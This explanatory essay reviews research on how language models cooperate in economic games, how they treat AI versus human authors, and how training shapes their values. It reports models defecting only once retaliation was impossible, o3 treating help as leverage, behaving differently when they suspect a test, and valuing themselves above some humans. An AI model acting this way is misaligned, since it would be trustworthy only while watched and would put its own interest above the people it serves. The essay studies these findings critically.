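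| Models | Contributed to the public good (of 100) | Gave in the prisoner's dilemma (of 100) | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 | 47%, 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 100, 96 | 41%, 32% |

Cooperation fell in every model family, but only slightly in Claude. If reasoning alone made models selfish, cooperation should have fallen about as much in Claude as in Gemini. The gap suggests that each company's training affects how its models use the extra reasoning, so a result from one family may not hold in another.

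Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason in steps. With five or six steps its contributions dropped by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in a third of trials. So the difference between o1 and GPT-4o can't be due only to some unrelated change in training. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". That aim was not in the rules of the game, and GPT-4o may have picked it up from the many texts that analyse such games for selfish players.

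The study's title comes from the claim that people give on impulse and keep their money when they reflect, but that finding failed to replicate in humans. So the models whose reasoning led them not to give were probably not reproducing a general human tendency.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could reward or fine one another and a group whose members could not. Llama 3.3 70B, a model without extended reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in a similar experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and in 69% of cases it gave five tokens or fewer.

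However, o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, giving 9.3 tokens on low, 11.1 on medium and 12.6 on high. The figure for high comes from a single run, in which about two-thirds of the choices were generous and nearly a third were free-riding. More reasoning may have made this model more erratic, but didn't simply make it greedier.

The instructions may matter more than the amount of reasoning. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) simulated 225 agents living in nine blocks with room for 50 each. Agents scored highest in a half-full block, and higher in a slightly crowded block than in a slightly empty one. An agent that moved from a block of 20 to a block of 30 would raise its own score by 0.08 but lower the combined score of everyone else in the two blocks by 1.36. Models such as o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves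 first by default, though they became more altruistic when agents could post messages on a shared board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 consistently put the group first, even when this lowered their own scores.

In Li and Shirado's study, DeepSeek-R1 had refused to cooperate in all 200 of its public goods and prisoner's dilemma trials. The most likely reason for the reversal is that Li and colleagues told the agents to consider both their own utility and everyone's. If a one-sentence instruction can change its behavior this much, R1 has no fixed degree of selfishness for reasoning to reveal.

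### Why cooperating is not caring

Suppose a player values each point that someone else gets at $w$ times a point of its own. Contributing to the public good loses the player 50 points and gains the others 150, so it contributes if $150w > 50$, or $w > 1/3$. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating loses it 100 points and gains its partner 200, so it cooperates if $w > 1/2$. In the dictator game, each point it gives up gains its partner only one point, so it gives only if $w > 1$.

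DeepSeek-V3 did the opposite of what this predicts. It gave away about half its points in the dictator game, where giving achieved least, but almost never gave in the prisoner's dilemma. No single value of $w$ produces that pattern. A norm of splitting things equally with someone who has nothing explains it better, and GPT-4o made an equal split in 99% of its dictator games. A model can follow such a norm without caring how the other player fares.

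A model's stated reasons don't settle what motivates it either. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous contributor in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, but its stated reason for one contribution was to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against treating the behaviour of any of the models they tested as evidence of moral reasoning.

A model's refusal to cooperate is just as hard to interpret, because the points can't be exchanged for anything and, in a one-off game, the other player may exist only as a line in the prompt. When o1 kept its points, it may have been solving what looked like a game theory exercise.

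*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) avoids part of this problem by letting agents help each other without direct sacrifice. Even slight care for its partners would then give an agent a reason to help. OpenAI's o3 explicitly considered withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private thoughts, compared with 0.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It also used terms such as "leverage", "bargaining position" and "negotiate" 373 times, although nothing in the environment involved a market.

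This is better evidence of an unhelpful disposition than a refusal to give up points is. But GPT-4.1-mini rarely reasoned this way and still did badly, because it wasn't competent enough at the task. Someone who saw only the results could have mistaken its incompetence for unwillingness.

### The last round

Newer models don't show a steady decline in cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while people cooperate in about 37% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

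Cooperation fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5%, but rose in Google's models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Greater capability therefore doesn't seem to consistently raise or lower cooperation. This is mildly reassuring about capability growth, but it also means a company's next model may treat people differently from its last one even if nobody intended the change.

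Affonso's most useful result concerns the final round. The models knew that most games would last ten rounds. A player that defects, keeping the benefit for itself, can expect the other to retaliate in a later round, but after round ten there are no more rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round one and more than 54% through round nine, then never in round ten. Anyone who had watched only the first nine rounds would have thought it fairly trustworthy. Like the AI that behaved well only because of a likely penalty, it gave no sign beforehand that its cooperation depended on little besides the threat of retaliation.

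Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may simply tend not to reason backwards from the end of the game.

Reciprocity could also explain the result. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and only 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. Let $q$ be the share of opponents who cooperated in round nine. If Opus simply kept returning whatever it received, its cooperation rate in round ten would be

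$$0.928q + 0.045(1-q)$$

This equals 56.9% when $q$ is about 59%, which is quite plausible, so Opus may have treated round ten like any other round. A model that returns favours is a good partner, but returning favours isn't enough to help a person too weak to do it any. Each frontier model also played against simple programs with fixed strategies, which have no welfare to care about, and played each combination only once.

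*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found similar reciprocity in Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. They cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. A partner's good or bad reputation also mattered, but the partner's emotion had no overall effect. If something like affective empathy guided these choices, we would expect the partner's emotion to matter. But an average effect of zero can hide effects that cancel out, and a game partner showing emotion is a poor substitute for someone in distress.

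### Principals, trainees and dictators

In most experiments on power, researchers tell a model that it has a high or low rank. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave six models roles such as school principal and teacher, and had them talk to each other. In human groups, leaders say "we" more and "I" less than other members do. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. When it had the higher rank, 1.7% of its words were words like "I" and 3.7% were words like "we", compared with 2.3% and 2.9% when it had the lower rank.

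High-ranking speakers were also more persuasive, and low-ranking ones were somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests. These gaps were smaller in larger models. High rank raised the persuasion success rate by 6.1 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but by only 1.6 in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-5 almost stopped being persuaded or complying with harmful requests when instructed not to show these effects.

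The study measured pronouns, language matching, persuasion and compliance, not empathy. A model told to play a principal may write the way principals talk in its training data, and the role gives it no control over anyone. The results therefore show that models can imitate how rank affects conversation, but not how having power would affect the way they treat people.

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) examined whether a model's assigned rank affects how much another model's opinion influences it. Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rated the sentiment of a film review, saw each other's ratings and could change their own. The copy labelled "junior trainee" moved its rating towards its partner's in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the "senior expert and team leader". This resembles the popular claim that powerful people ignore others, but it may have been a sensible response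 to false labels, since a senior expert's opinion is usually better evidence than a trainee's. The difference disappeared when a weaker model received the senior label and a stronger one the junior label.

The dictator game comes closer to testing concern for a weaker party, because the partner has nothing and can neither refuse nor retaliate. All four model families gave less in this game when they reasoned, including Claude. With extended thinking, Claude still contributed to the public good in 93 of 100 trials, but its average gift in the dictator game fell by about a fifth. o1 gave nothing in 16% of its dictator games.

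Li and Shirado also told models that one player had taken points from another, passive player. The model could give up six points to make the taker lose 30. GPT-4o did this in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59, and Gemini's reasoning version also punished less. In the DeepSeek and Claude families, reasoning led to more punishment. The penalty does nothing for the victim, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model will defend one. A model could punish the taker out of respect for rules, and a model that cared only about the victim would have no reason to punish.

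### A taste for AI prose

A powerful AI might treat other AIs as its own kind and humans as outsiders. Models do learn human group bias. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…". Nearly all the base models, which have had no training as assistants, wrote favourably about the in-group and disparagingly about the out-group, as did some of the models with further training. This shows how widespread the pattern is in human writing, but a model that completes sentences this way doesn't necessarily side with any group.

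Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models two descriptions of the same product, paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, models picked it for 89% of products, while human judges picked it for 36%. The gaps were smaller for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). The human figures are rough because there were only 13 judges. Laurito and colleagues worry that AI assistants could discriminate against people who write their own text.

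Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that the models might simply favor a certain style, or that the AI text might be better written. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, so the human versions weren't amateur work. This answer weakens the objection about quality but not the one about style.

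Later evidence favours style as the explanation. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to see whether models liked their own writing more than other models' writing. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it may not exist.

Models' bias toward AI-written text reverses when labels say who wrote it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models judging literary style chose the AI text about half the time when it had no label. They chose it only 39.6% of the time when it was correctly labelled as AI-written, and 62.7% when it was labelled as human-written. Even the label "written by an award-winning AI" made them less likely to choose it. Models therefore seem to like AI prose but to be prejudiced against AI authors, which is nearly the opposite of loyalty to their own kind. Their liking for AI prose can still harm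 people, for example when a seller loses a customer because an AI assistant preferred a competitor's machine-written advertisement.

### When the other side is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 64 AI agents into two meaningless groups and had each agent divide points between two others by choosing one of 13 splits. The agents favoured their own group, but this bias disappeared when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human.

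Unfairness towards humans could return when agents were unsure whether the others were really human. Wang and colleagues think that models have learned a norm of fairness towards humans, which applies only when they believe they are dealing with one. If so, a model could keep the norm and still treat a person unfairly because it mistook them for an automated account. An AI that meets people mostly through text and other software could easily make this mistake.

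*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whose opinions models follow and found a similar exception for humans. Each of 12 models answered questions after seeing seven others give the same wrong answer. The table shows how often models switched to that answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Share of trials in which the model followed |
|---|---|
| Participants with no label | 13.3% |
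| Other AIs | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Members of the model's own arbitrary colour group | 16.4% |
| Members of the other colour group | 4.2% |

Models followed other AIs slightly more than unlabelled participants. They strongly discounted the other colour group but didn't clearly discount humans. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to people may protect humans from the usual bias against other groups. Or the models may have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human. Reasoning before answering made models less generous in some games, but in this experiment it halved how often they followed the crowd and made most of the group effects too small to detect.

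### Do larger models have firmer values?

Inconsistent answers of this kind could mean that models have no stable values at all. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that values do emerge as models grow. They asked models to choose between many pairs of imagined outcomes and checked whether one underlying scale could explain the choices. On their approach, the chance that a model prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$ is

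$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how much the model values an outcome on average, $\sigma$ is how much that value varies, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. If $x$ is worth one unit more than $y$ and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. In some cases, models valued themselves above some humans.

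If larger models really do have more coherent values, any care or indifference they have toward humans may be harder to change. But more capable models also answer arithmetic questions more consistently, so their consistency about outcomes might only show that they are better at playing one character throughout. The choices are also hypothetical, and forcing a model to choose between two lives produces a ranking even if it would treat them as equal given the option.

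The order of the options can also influence the answers. In the product, paper and film choices that Żatuchin reanalysed, order alone decided a median of 40% of items in the runs that recorded order. Researchers often show both orders and average the results, but this makes a model that always picks the first option look as if it values the two equally. A ranking in which a model puts itself above people also seems to conflict with the finding that models prefer text they believe a human wrote. One of these tests may be misleading, or models may have no general attitude to humans that both tests could detect.

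### Teaching answers and teaching reasons

Developers can train good behaviour directly, but an AI with new powers would meet situations that its training didn't include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested how far such training carries over to new situations in older Claude models. Training a model on cases much like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its results on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Training a model instead to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

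This suggests that a model learns something more general from the reasons for good conduct than from examples of the correct answer. Care taught through reasons might therefore be more likely to last in new circumstances, though facing a fictional dilemma is a much smaller change for a model than gaining control over people's lives. A model could also learn to avoid misbehaviour such as blackmail without caring about people's wellbeing.

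### Borrowed empathy and pretend power

None of the models in these games acquired their cooperative behaviour through a known empathy mechanism. They learned from human writing and then from training that rewards responses people approve of. In Byrnes's terms, that is closer to Approval Reward than to Sympathy Reward, although nobody has shown that either resembles what happens inside a language model. If Claude keeps cooperating when it reasons and o1 doesn't, the difference may be due to how the two companies train their models rather than to empathy. The small model trained for self-other overlap had a relevant mechanism, but its developers tested it only for deception.

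The models' power was also pretend. A dictator in these games controls 100 worthless points, and the experimenter can end the session at any time. A model told "you are the principal" can still only write the next reply. Even in the final round, Gemini was free from only one form of retaliation by one opponent in one game.

Finally, most of these models had good reason to think they were being tested. Li and Shirado told the model at the start of each session that it was in a study, and their games appear in many textbooks. A model may behave better if it suspects a test of its ethics, as people do when someone is watching, or worse if it thinks the question is a game theory exercise with a selfish correct answer. Removing the word "study" wouldn't help much, because a capable model can recognize a prisoner's dilemma without being told.
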